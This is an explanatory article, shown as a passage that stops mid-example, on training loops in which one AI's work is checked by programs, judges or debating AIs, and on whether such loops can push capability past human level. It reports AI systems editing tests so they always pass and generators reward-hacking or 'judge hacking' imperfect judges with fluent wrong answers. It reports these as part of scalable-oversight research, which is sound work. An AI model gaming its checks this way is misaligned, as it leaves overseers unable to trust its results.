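# AI systems that check or debate each other's work, and whether this can carry capability past human level

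## How one AI can check another, and what "past human level" means

A checking loop is a way of training AI in which one system, the *generator*, produces a piece of work and a *checker* judges whether it is right. The checker can be a short program, another AI, a person, or a person with AI help. Developers use the verdict to train the next version of the generator and repeat the cycle thousands of times, hoping the generator will become better at the task than the people who built it.

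The older methods need people to write solutions for the system to copy or to mark its attempts one by one. This is slow and costly, and people can't reliably mark work they don't understand. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) warns that even reliable expert data may limit how well a system trained on it can perform. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) raises the same concern about language models that learn by imitating human reasoning.

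### The loop on an arithmetic puzzle

The number puzzle Countdown is small enough to show the whole loop. The player gets a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of 25, 30, 3 and 4 with the target 32. The generator is a language model, which writes its attempt piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that it has learnt. The checker is a few lines of code. One round might go like this:

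1. The model writes four attempts at the puzzle: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which makes 32; 30 + 3 + 4 − 25, which makes 12; 30 × 4 − 25 × 3, which makes 45; and 25 + 3 + 4, which makes 32 but leaves out the 30.
2. The program works out each total, compares it with the target and confirms that every number appears exactly once. The first attempt earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. The right attempt stands 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it.
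4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its probabilities, so that text like the first attempt becomes a little more likely and text like the others a little less. The adjusted model goes on to the next puzzle.

This is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Nobody shows the model a correct solution. It learns only from the reward, so a mistake in the reward affects what it learns. If the program had checked only the total, it would have rewarded 25 + 3 + 4 as well, and the model would have begun to learn that it can drop an inconvenient number. Wrong work that the checker accepts is called a *false positive*.

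The details vary between teams. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the scheme above with five attempts per puzzle. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) gives a reward of 0.1 for the right format and a further 0.9 for the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* uses 16 attempts at each question and divides each difference from the average by the spread of the group's rewards. It also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. In any scheme that compares attempts with their group average, the model learns nothing from a puzzle when all attempts earn the same reward, because every difference is zero. Training can therefore reinforce right answers only if the model already produces them occasionally.

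Because of this dependence on the generator, a flawless checker does not guarantee much improvement by itself. Gandhi and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same checker, four attempts per puzzle and 250 training steps. Both started at a similarly low level, but Qwen finished at about 60% correct and Llama at about 30%. Qwen already tended to test its intermediate results and abandon failing approaches, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. Llama caught up with Qwen when the researchers first trained it on worked examples of this behaviour, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

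On the other hand, a model can solve larger puzzles than those it trained on. Park and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on bigger ones. With 32 tries per puzzle, the models found at least one right answer to 68–75% of the five-number puzzles and 41–45% of the six-number ones. Counting every order, bracketing and choice of operations, there are 7,680 possible expressions with four numbers and about 31 million with six, though many are equivalent. Checking a six-number expression still takes only five operations. Checking loops rely on problems like this, whose answers are hard to find but easy to recognise.

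A checker for Countdown needs no answer key, because it tests the property that makes an answer right. For most mathematics questions the checker does need a key, so it can mark only questions that somebody has already answered. In *DeepSeek-R1* a program compares the model's final answer with the *ground truth*, the correct answer, known independently of the checker. After 10,400 training steps of this kind on mathematics, coding and logic, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. When the team sampled several answers and took the most common one, it reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor.

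### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The clearest historical case of a loop that went past human level is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network took a board position and output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations guided by the network, and the search usually selected a stronger move than the network's first choice. At the end of the game, a program scored the final position by the rules and recorded +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had selected and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network guided the searches in the next games, which made those searches better.

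Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, giving it no knowledge of Go beyond the rules and the geometry of the board. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The claim of superhuman play thus rests on matches against programs that had beaten the best humans, but the margins are so large that this hardly weakens it.

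The team also trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. This network became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences of professional Go and later came to favor variations that were new to professionals.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, was the same idea in a more general form. One algorithm learned chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. These are the final results from Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*:

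| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 9 hours | Stockfish, computer champion of 2016 | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | about 12 hours | Elmo, computer champion of 2017 | 91.2% of games won |
| Go | about 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 61% of games won |

The training times were short in large part because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the games. The team trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well.

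A perfect checker made all this possible. The rules of Go determine the winner without error and with almost no computation, so the team could judge millions of games. The rules also work as well for two superhuman players as for two beginners. Self-play gave the learner an opponent that improved at the same rate, which a fixed set of puzzles can't provide.

Even in Go, the checker needed some design. Human scoring conventions give no definite result when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the team used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training. To save computing time, they also let the program resign games that looked lost, which meant that the network's own estimate decided those games instead of the rules. They switched resignation off in a tenth of the games to measure how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and kept such mistakes below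 5%.

### Kinds of checker, from strict to loose

A strict checker applies a fixed rule, so it gives the same verdict every time and the generator cannot persuade it. Most work that people want an AI to do has no fixed rule for judging whether it is good, so developers have to use looser checkers. These can generally assess a wider range of work.

Game rules and the Countdown program are among the strictest checks, and automated tests for computer code are nearly as strict. The tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and they are stored in files that can be edited. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that when developers set up a training environment that uses such tests slightly wrongly, AI systems often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always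 pass.

The software mathematicians use for formal proofs contains a small program, the *kernel*, that accepts or rejects each logical step. Its rules are as fixed as those of chess, and it is stricter than any set of tests because it checks the whole argument rather than a sample of cases. Someone must first translate the mathematics into a language the kernel can read.

The next kind of checker is a trained AI judge, a model that has learned to score answers. DeepSeek-AI used one for qualities that no rule captures, such as helpfulness. An existing model compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team trained the judge on 66,000 pairs where the preference was clear. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks, because a generator under long training finds ways to get high scores without answering well,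 which is called *reward hacking*. For the same reason, the team used the judge's scores only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

In the loosest arrangement, a human judges with help from AI. A *critic*, an AI that looks for flaws, may point them out to the judge, or two AIs may argue opposite sides of a debate and the judge decides who won. Humans can judge almost any subject, but they are slow, their judgements differ, and a persuasive speaker can mislead them.

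### Two meanings of "past human level"

People use the phrase "past human level" for two achievements that are easy to confuse. In the first, an AI does better than people at a task where somebody or something can still mark the results, as AlphaZero did at shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, a popular account on DeepMind's website, quote Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, as saying that some of the program's moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, go against shogi theory and look dangerous to a human eye. Even when a champion could not readily judge a move, anyone who knew the rules could see who won the game. The mathematics scores of DeepSeek-R1-Zero are a weaker example, because the comparison was with the average competitor and people had supplied the answers.

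AI systems have passed human level in this first sense more than once. Li and colleagues describe systems that match and sometimes surpass human experts on a range of demanding tasks, and they list training environments with automatic verdicts among the main causes.

The second achievement would be to do good work that no person can mark. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the problem as giving useful feedback on something that the supervisor can neither do nor check, such as a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. Methods that attempt this are called *scalable oversight*. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. It makes many choices that have several defensible answers, and it could compute hundreds of statistics on different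 subgroups and then write up whichever looked most surprising. The finished paper might read well, but an expert would find it very hard to judge directly, and it has no clear outcome, like checkmate in chess, to show whether the work succeeded. This example is at the edge of what an expert can mark, and the problem gets worse as systems improve.

AlphaZero's success is little evidence about this second case, because its referee never had to understand the play. For a loop to produce reliable work that people cannot mark, either a strict checker must be able to check that work, as a proof kernel does for some mathematics, or a loose checker must stay accurate beyond the judge's understanding. Debate is one proposal for the latter. Another is *bootstrapping*, which uses the present system to produce the training signal for a more capable one. In iterated amplification, for example, people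 oversee each new model with the help of earlier ones. Whether any of this works on tasks that nobody can mark is unknown and hard to test. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that a test would have to measure improvement on questions where people do not even know what a better answer looks like.

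## Choosing a checker: how its errors limit what the loop can learn

The Countdown models and AlphaGo Zero had checkers that almost never made mistakes. For tasks with less clear-cut answers, the checker will sometimes be wrong. Anyone building a loop for such tasks needs to know how many errors it can tolerate, which depends on both the generator and the checker.

### How many of the accepted answers are right

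Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right. The checker accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, the false-positive rate. Of all the answers, a share pt is then right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The proportion of right answers in the accepted set is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the generator writes 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are right. A checker that accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones will accept 900 of each, so half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

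| Share right before checking (p) | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Share right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 90% |

With the same checker, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 91% on the easier problems to 8% on problems that the generator solves once in a thousand tries. Out of 100,000 answers to these harder problems, only 100 are right, and the checker accepts 90 of them along with 999 wrong ones. To bring the share back to 90%, it could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong answers. Harder problems therefore need a stricter checker, but people and learned judges tend to make more mistakes on them, which is a problem for a loop meant to pass human level.

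Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the checker accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by t/f, so a small f can make up for a mediocre t. In the 8% case, accepting every right answer would only raise the share of accepted answers that are right to 9%. A checker that accepted half as many right answers but a hundred times fewer wrong ones would raise it to 82%.

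An accepted set in which 8% of the answers are right is still far better than the generator's original 0.1%. If the checker's errors were random, and the generator learned to reproduce the accepted set exactly, a second pass through the same checker would raise the share to 89%. Reinforcement learning can also cope with random errors. If every accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is f plus (t − f) times the share of right answers, where t and f are the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong answers. The average reward therefore rises with the share of right answers, provided t is larger than f.

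But real checkers err in patterns. Suppose the 1% of wrong answers that get through all share one flaw, which the checker never detects. A second pass then removes none of them, and the share of right answers stays at about 8%. How far a loop can go therefore depends both on f and on whether the generator can learn to produce the mistakes that the checker misses.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

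For some problems, a nearly perfect checker needs little time or computing power. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Finding the factors of even a small number like 8,051 by hand takes a good deal of trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds sudoku and crossword puzzles. A sudoku solver may have to try many combinations, but a checker only has to compare the filled-in grid with the printed clues and look for repeated digits in each row, column and box.

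Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this intuition into something that researchers can measure. Their *generation-verification gap* is the improvement that comes from filtering a generator's answers through a checker:

gap = J(answers after filtering) − J(all answers)

Here J is the average score against the ground truth, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a single question, with a checker that only accepts or rejects, the gap is the formula above minus p. A checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 gives a gap of 40 percentage points when the generator is right 10% of the time. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate gives a gap of zero. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so the team also used a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest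 improvement possible.

The researchers measured the gap on several families of language models, mostly with each model judging its own answers. A model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each one. On a set of 3,610 trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from about 9% to about 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing on the puzzles, which shows that a problem with simple rules for checking can still be too hard for a given model to check.

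When one model checked another, the gap was larger for more capable checkers and smaller for more capable generators, whose remaining mistakes were harder to detect. The gap was not always positive when a smaller model checked a larger one. A loop that improves its generator but not its checker will therefore probably gain less from filtering with each round, even if the generator never learns to exploit the checker.

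One easy way to lower f is to accept an answer only if it passes several different checks. If two checks each accept 1% of wrong answers and their errors are unrelated, together they accept only 0.01%. Song and colleagues tried this with three ways of asking the model for a verdict. For the largest Qwen-2 model on mathematics problems, each check alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and using all three together raised it modestly, to 3.7.

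### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

If checking were always easier than doing, people could hand difficult work to AI systems and inspect the results. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this hope rests on a biased choice of examples. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists widely believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth points out that this comparison covers only problems that are already easy to check.

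His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but deciding whether someone else's program will stop can be impossible, because no procedure gives the right answer for every program.

One of several replies in the discussion under the post is that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and gets one too tangled to judge, can ask for a simpler one. Another reply is that the example leaves out the proof. In the theory of NP, the checker examines a solution together with its supporting evidence, so the author of the program should have to explain why it stops.

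Factorisation is a good test because either side can use it as an example. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two large prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but practically impossible to check that a number has this form from the product alone. If the author also has to hand over the primes, checking is easy. The replies hold up well here, and they suggest rewarding the generator only for work that comes with evidence the checker can follow. Many websites do something similar with visitors' posts. Harmful HTML, the code that web pages consist of, is hard to recognise, so these sites accept only a simpler format that is easy to check. By the arithmetic above, such strictness does little harm as long as some right answers still get through. But the loop can't learn to solve a problem if every right answer to it is hard to follow.

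The replies are less convincing for software security. In the same discussion, a defender of Wentworth's position argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a program is secure, because the checker's method must work for any program it receives, including one that an adversary has designed to fool it. The opposing side answers that security holes are hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points them out, and that another AI could do the searching. If a hole is in doubt, an expert can try to break in through it. Another participant objects that fixing one confirmed hole after another never establishes that none remain. Both points seem right. A critic can make it much easier to reject bad work, but the loop also has to accept good work, and for that the critic's failure to find a flaw has to be evidence that the work is sound.

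Wentworth later made his argument with everyday examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He disagrees with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who, on Wentworth's account, thinks that checking is generally easy and that people can therefore delegate most alignment research to AI. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any object in his house would reveal flaws that he never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Asking for a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him may not help, because he doubts that he could check it. He doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

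One reply to this post is that we should compare judging a thing with making one of the same quality. Most people can pick a usable refrigerator but few could build one, so delegation still leaves them better off. Being able to pick a usable product is not enough for a checking loop, which trains the generator on thousands of verdicts. That training doesn't penalize a flaw the checker consistently misses.

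In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes a middle position. He argues that some kinds of research are easier to evaluate than others, and that the prospects are best where experiments or formal methods can test the results. The evidence fits this view better than either general claim. Song and colleagues found practically no gap on trivia and a large one on sudoku, though only for models that were capable enough. So a builder has to measure t and f for the particular checker and kind of work.

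One participant in the second discussion distinguishes two kinds of work that are hard to check. In the first, the reviewer knows they can't follow the work, so they can reject it or ask for an explanation. In the second, which is the risky kind, the reviewer overlooks something and confidently approves the work, so they see no reason to send it back. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks of this risky kind, where there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect undetected errors even from AI systems that are not trying to deceive anyone.

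### Judge hacking

Training makes such errors more frequent. If some style of wrong answer reliably wins the judge's approval and is easier to produce than a right answer, the generator will drift towards it. This form of reward hacking is called *judge hacking*, and it requires no intention to deceive.

Accuracy figures from before training can therefore be misleading. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of answers written by two models, one of which was also a judge. The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with the ground truth 89.55% of the time across eight sets of questions. But the judges had the reference answers, which a judge of new work would not have, and the models that wrote the answers had never trained against these judges. Average accuracy can also hide a high f. One of the two models solved 95.45% of the problems in GSM8K, a set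 of school math word problems, so a judge that accepted all of its answers there would have scored 95.45%.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens when training pushes too hard against an imperfect judge. They used one learned scoring model as a "gold" standard in place of the truth and trained generators on the scores of weaker proxy models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score suggested that all was well. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

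R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's answers have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under this formula, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero when d is e times larger, or about 2.7 times.

The two constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the team could predict the gold score that training would reach. Larger generators exploited the proxy's errors about as much as smaller ones did. Penalizing a generator for moving away from its starting model, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve its gold score at a given distance from that model.

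Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate scoring model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the safe distance depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, which the formula does not specify.

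### Training against a judge that never changes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was useful for a while before it became harmful. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports less benefit. The generators were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that had first been trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. They began at 33% and 61% correct on 200 held-out problems.

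The judges were ready-made language models that stayed frozen throughout training. A judge saw a problem and a proposed solution, without a reference answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no". Training compared each attempt with its group, using eight attempts per problem, and ran for 150 to 250 steps. Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and generator, with two to four runs of each.

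In none of the 12 did average held-out accuracy rise by more than 4 points at any stage, which is about the size of the sampling error. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. These are the results for the smaller generator, starting with the judge that was best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training:

| Judge | Judge quality before training (AUC) | Held-out accuracy after 150 steps (33% at the start) | Held-out answers accepted, before and after | Wrong answers accepted (f), before training and in steps 101–150 |
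|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |

AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how misleading an early measurement can be. For the 3B Qwen judge, f was 27% before training and 86% within 150 steps, because the generator had moved to the kinds of wrong answer that the unchanged judge accepts.

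Most of the answers that fooled a judge contained ordinary mistakes in fluent prose. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge accepted this with a score of 0.82 out of 1. In a sample of 220 such answers, the first error was a wrong plan for the solution in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54.

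A builder watching the training runs could easily have missed the problem, because the share of right answers among the training attempts rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. With the 3B Qwen judge, it rose from 24% to 39% for the smaller generator. Wang examined four of these cases and found that the models were mostly becoming more consistent. Their random samples more often matched the answer they were already most likely to give, and that answer was right about as often as before.

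To see how far the judges were responsible for these results, Wang repeated the training with the ground truth as the reward. The larger generator gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. It had not made such a gain with any of the judges. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, which is within the range of chance, so the judges may have had little to do with its failure to improve. The weak judges do seem to have caused its steep losses, since it ended the ground-truth runs at 32%, close to where it had started.

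Judges with a higher AUC before training were eventually hacked less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge resisted hacking better, but size was a poor guide across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. Wang also tested whether hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the generator's. In the main comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its generator was the weaker judge overall, and its generator fooled it 3.5 times sooner. This result counts against the idea, but Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's advantage from that of its overall ability.

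Another reason for caution is that the study is a single-author preprint, with computations and manuscript by Claude Opus 5.5 under Wang's direction. It covers one kind of problem, very small generators, and judges that answered without reasoning first. Wang added the analysis of held-out accuracy and the correlations after seeing results, but the ground-truth comparison followed a plan fixed in advance. Wang cites other work in which more accurate, specially trained checkers were still hacked, so a high AUC does not guarantee that a checker will resist hacking.

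For work beyond human level, the largest gap in this evidence is that the judge was nearly always at least as capable as the generator. The one exception, a 0.6B-parameter judge, was about as good at the problems as the generator. By the end, it accepted 99% of wrong answers, much like the 1.5B Qwen judge did with the same generator.

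## Setting up a debate: the rules and what they guarantee

The judge that accepted 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28 had to find the mistake on its own. In a debate, a second AI earns a reward for finding the mistake and pointing it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers a human judge could not check unaided. It has five rules:

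1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The rewards are opposite, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling a human judge to favour whichever debater made the most useful true statement. Unlike school debaters, who are assigned sides, these debaters choose their own answers, so the rules never force either of them to lie. A debater needs to expose only one flaw to win, however many good points the opponent has made. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

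In the paper's first example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement, so the debate has to continue until one debater can say nothing more to change the verdict. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Alaska was not the best answer.

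### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows how a judge can settle a claim without checking all of it. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The right answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She has to give a separate count for each half of the range, and Bob names the half he disputes. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

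| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 | 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 | 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 2 | 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 51 |

After six rounds, they disagree only about whether 51 is prime. The judge tries a few small divisors, finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and awards Bob the win. Apart from this test, the judge only had to confirm that Alice's two counts added up to her previous claim. Because her total was false, at least one of the two counts was false in every round, and Bob always challenged a false one. If Alice had started with 18 and told the truth about every range, Bob could not have found a number that proved her wrong.

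A judge could easily count the primes up to 64 without help. Doubling the range adds only one round to the debate, so a debate about the number of primes up to 2^200 takes 200 rounds. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting them would need roughly 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

The justification for a count is a tree of smaller counts, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose well. If Bob had disputed the range from 1 to 32, where Alice's count was right, she would have won with a wrong total.

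### Why lying would have to be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. For the claim to hold, an opponent must be able to find the flaw in a false argument and show it within the length limit, and the judge must recognise it. The honest debater must also be able to answer false objections, or a liar could win by attacking true answers.

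Irving and colleagues hope that, if all this holds, the game has only honest equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing its own strategy alone. A debater who lies would then lose to one who exposes the lie, so training debaters to win would also train them to be honest. The two debaters must be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of the same model meets this requirement.

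Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to settle. The judge should therefore reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully defends that admission, as with any other answer. Otherwise, a debater could safely answer "nobody can know" to every question.

AlphaZero's self-play gives some reason for optimism because it already resembles such a debate, with the rules of the game as the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats games where players have opposite rewards as debates about who wins, but acknowledges that few problems take this form.

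### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing a single pixel of the digit to reveal, six in total or four in a harder version, and could not alter the pixels.

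The judge was a neural network that the team had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It then stayed fixed. The team did not train the debaters at all. Each was a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before every move, with full access to the judge. These are the shares of images on which the judge alone, or the honest debater, was successful:

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the false digit | Debate, liar names one digit in advance |
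|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the last column, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible false digits for an image to count as a win. Even so, having to name a digit in advance made lying much harder, because the honest debater could choose pixels that ruled out that digit. When the liar still succeeded, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because debaters could not show blank pixels. An empty spot where an 8 would have ink helps prove that a digit is not an 8.

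The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage when the debaters play almost perfectly and can't fake the evidence. It is weak evidence about human judges or arguments in words. The debaters also had more information than the judge, which is different from being better at reasoning. Much of the later evidence has the same limitation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most positive findings on debate come from settings where the judge can't see the reference material.

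### What an ideal debate can decide

To find out how far debate could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that never makes mistakes but has limited time, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The judge runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Trying every combination usually takes *exponential time*, where each extra symbol in the question multiplies the work.

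Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, so this judge needs no help with them.
- NP, which came up in the dispute over checking, contains the problems where a "yes" has evidence that the judge can check in polynomial time, such as a large sudoku.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the program can reuse its memory, it may run for an exponential number of steps.

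Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe each class is larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

Chess problems show why an opponent lets a judge check harder claims. If the claim is that White has mate in one, Alice shows the move and the judge sees that it is checkmate. This is like NP, where a single piece of evidence is enough. If the claim is mate in two, there must be a first move such that, *for every* reply by Black, White has a second move that gives mate. Alice can't prove this by showing one sequence of moves, because Black might have a better reply.

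If Black has 30 possible replies to each move, a complete written solution covers 30 lines of play for a mate in two and 30^4, or 810,000, for a mate in five. In a debate, Bob plays Black and chooses the reply he thinks will refute Alice's claim. If the best reply fails, all the others fail too, so the judge only has to follow one line of at most nine moves. Each additional round, a reply by Black and an answer by White, multiplies the number of lines in the written solution by 30 but adds only two moves to the debate.

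A debate with a fixed number of turns can decide the problems at one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and each extra turn takes it one level higher. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

The halving method from the prime count explains why this works. A computation with little memory may run for 2^n steps, but the contents of its memory at any moment are short enough to write down. Alice states the contents at the end and halfway through, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat the process on that half. After n rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out. The game can't decide anything outside PSPACE, because a program could work out the winner by trying all possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory.

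Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect to train systems that solve every PSPACE problem. The theorem does establish that a judge with little time can, in principle, supervise exponentially more capable debaters.

A theorem from 1992 shows that a judge who asks random questions can verify any PSPACE computation with only one untrusted machine. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) explains that the theorem covers only tasks with an exact mathematical definition, so it fails when some steps of the computation consist of asking a person for a judgement that no formula describes. The paper shows that competition between two debaters can still make checking efficient in such cases.

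### Cross-examination

The PSPACE argument works only if Alice can state exactly what she means. In ordinary language, she may be able to change the meaning of a claim depending on how Bob attacks it. Suppose she says there are 11 primes up to 30, when there are 10. She splits them into six primes from 1 to 13 and five from 13 to 30. Each count is right if its range includes 13, but then she has counted 13 twice. If Bob objects to the overlap, she can say the second range starts after 13, and if he disputes the second count, she can say the range includes 13.

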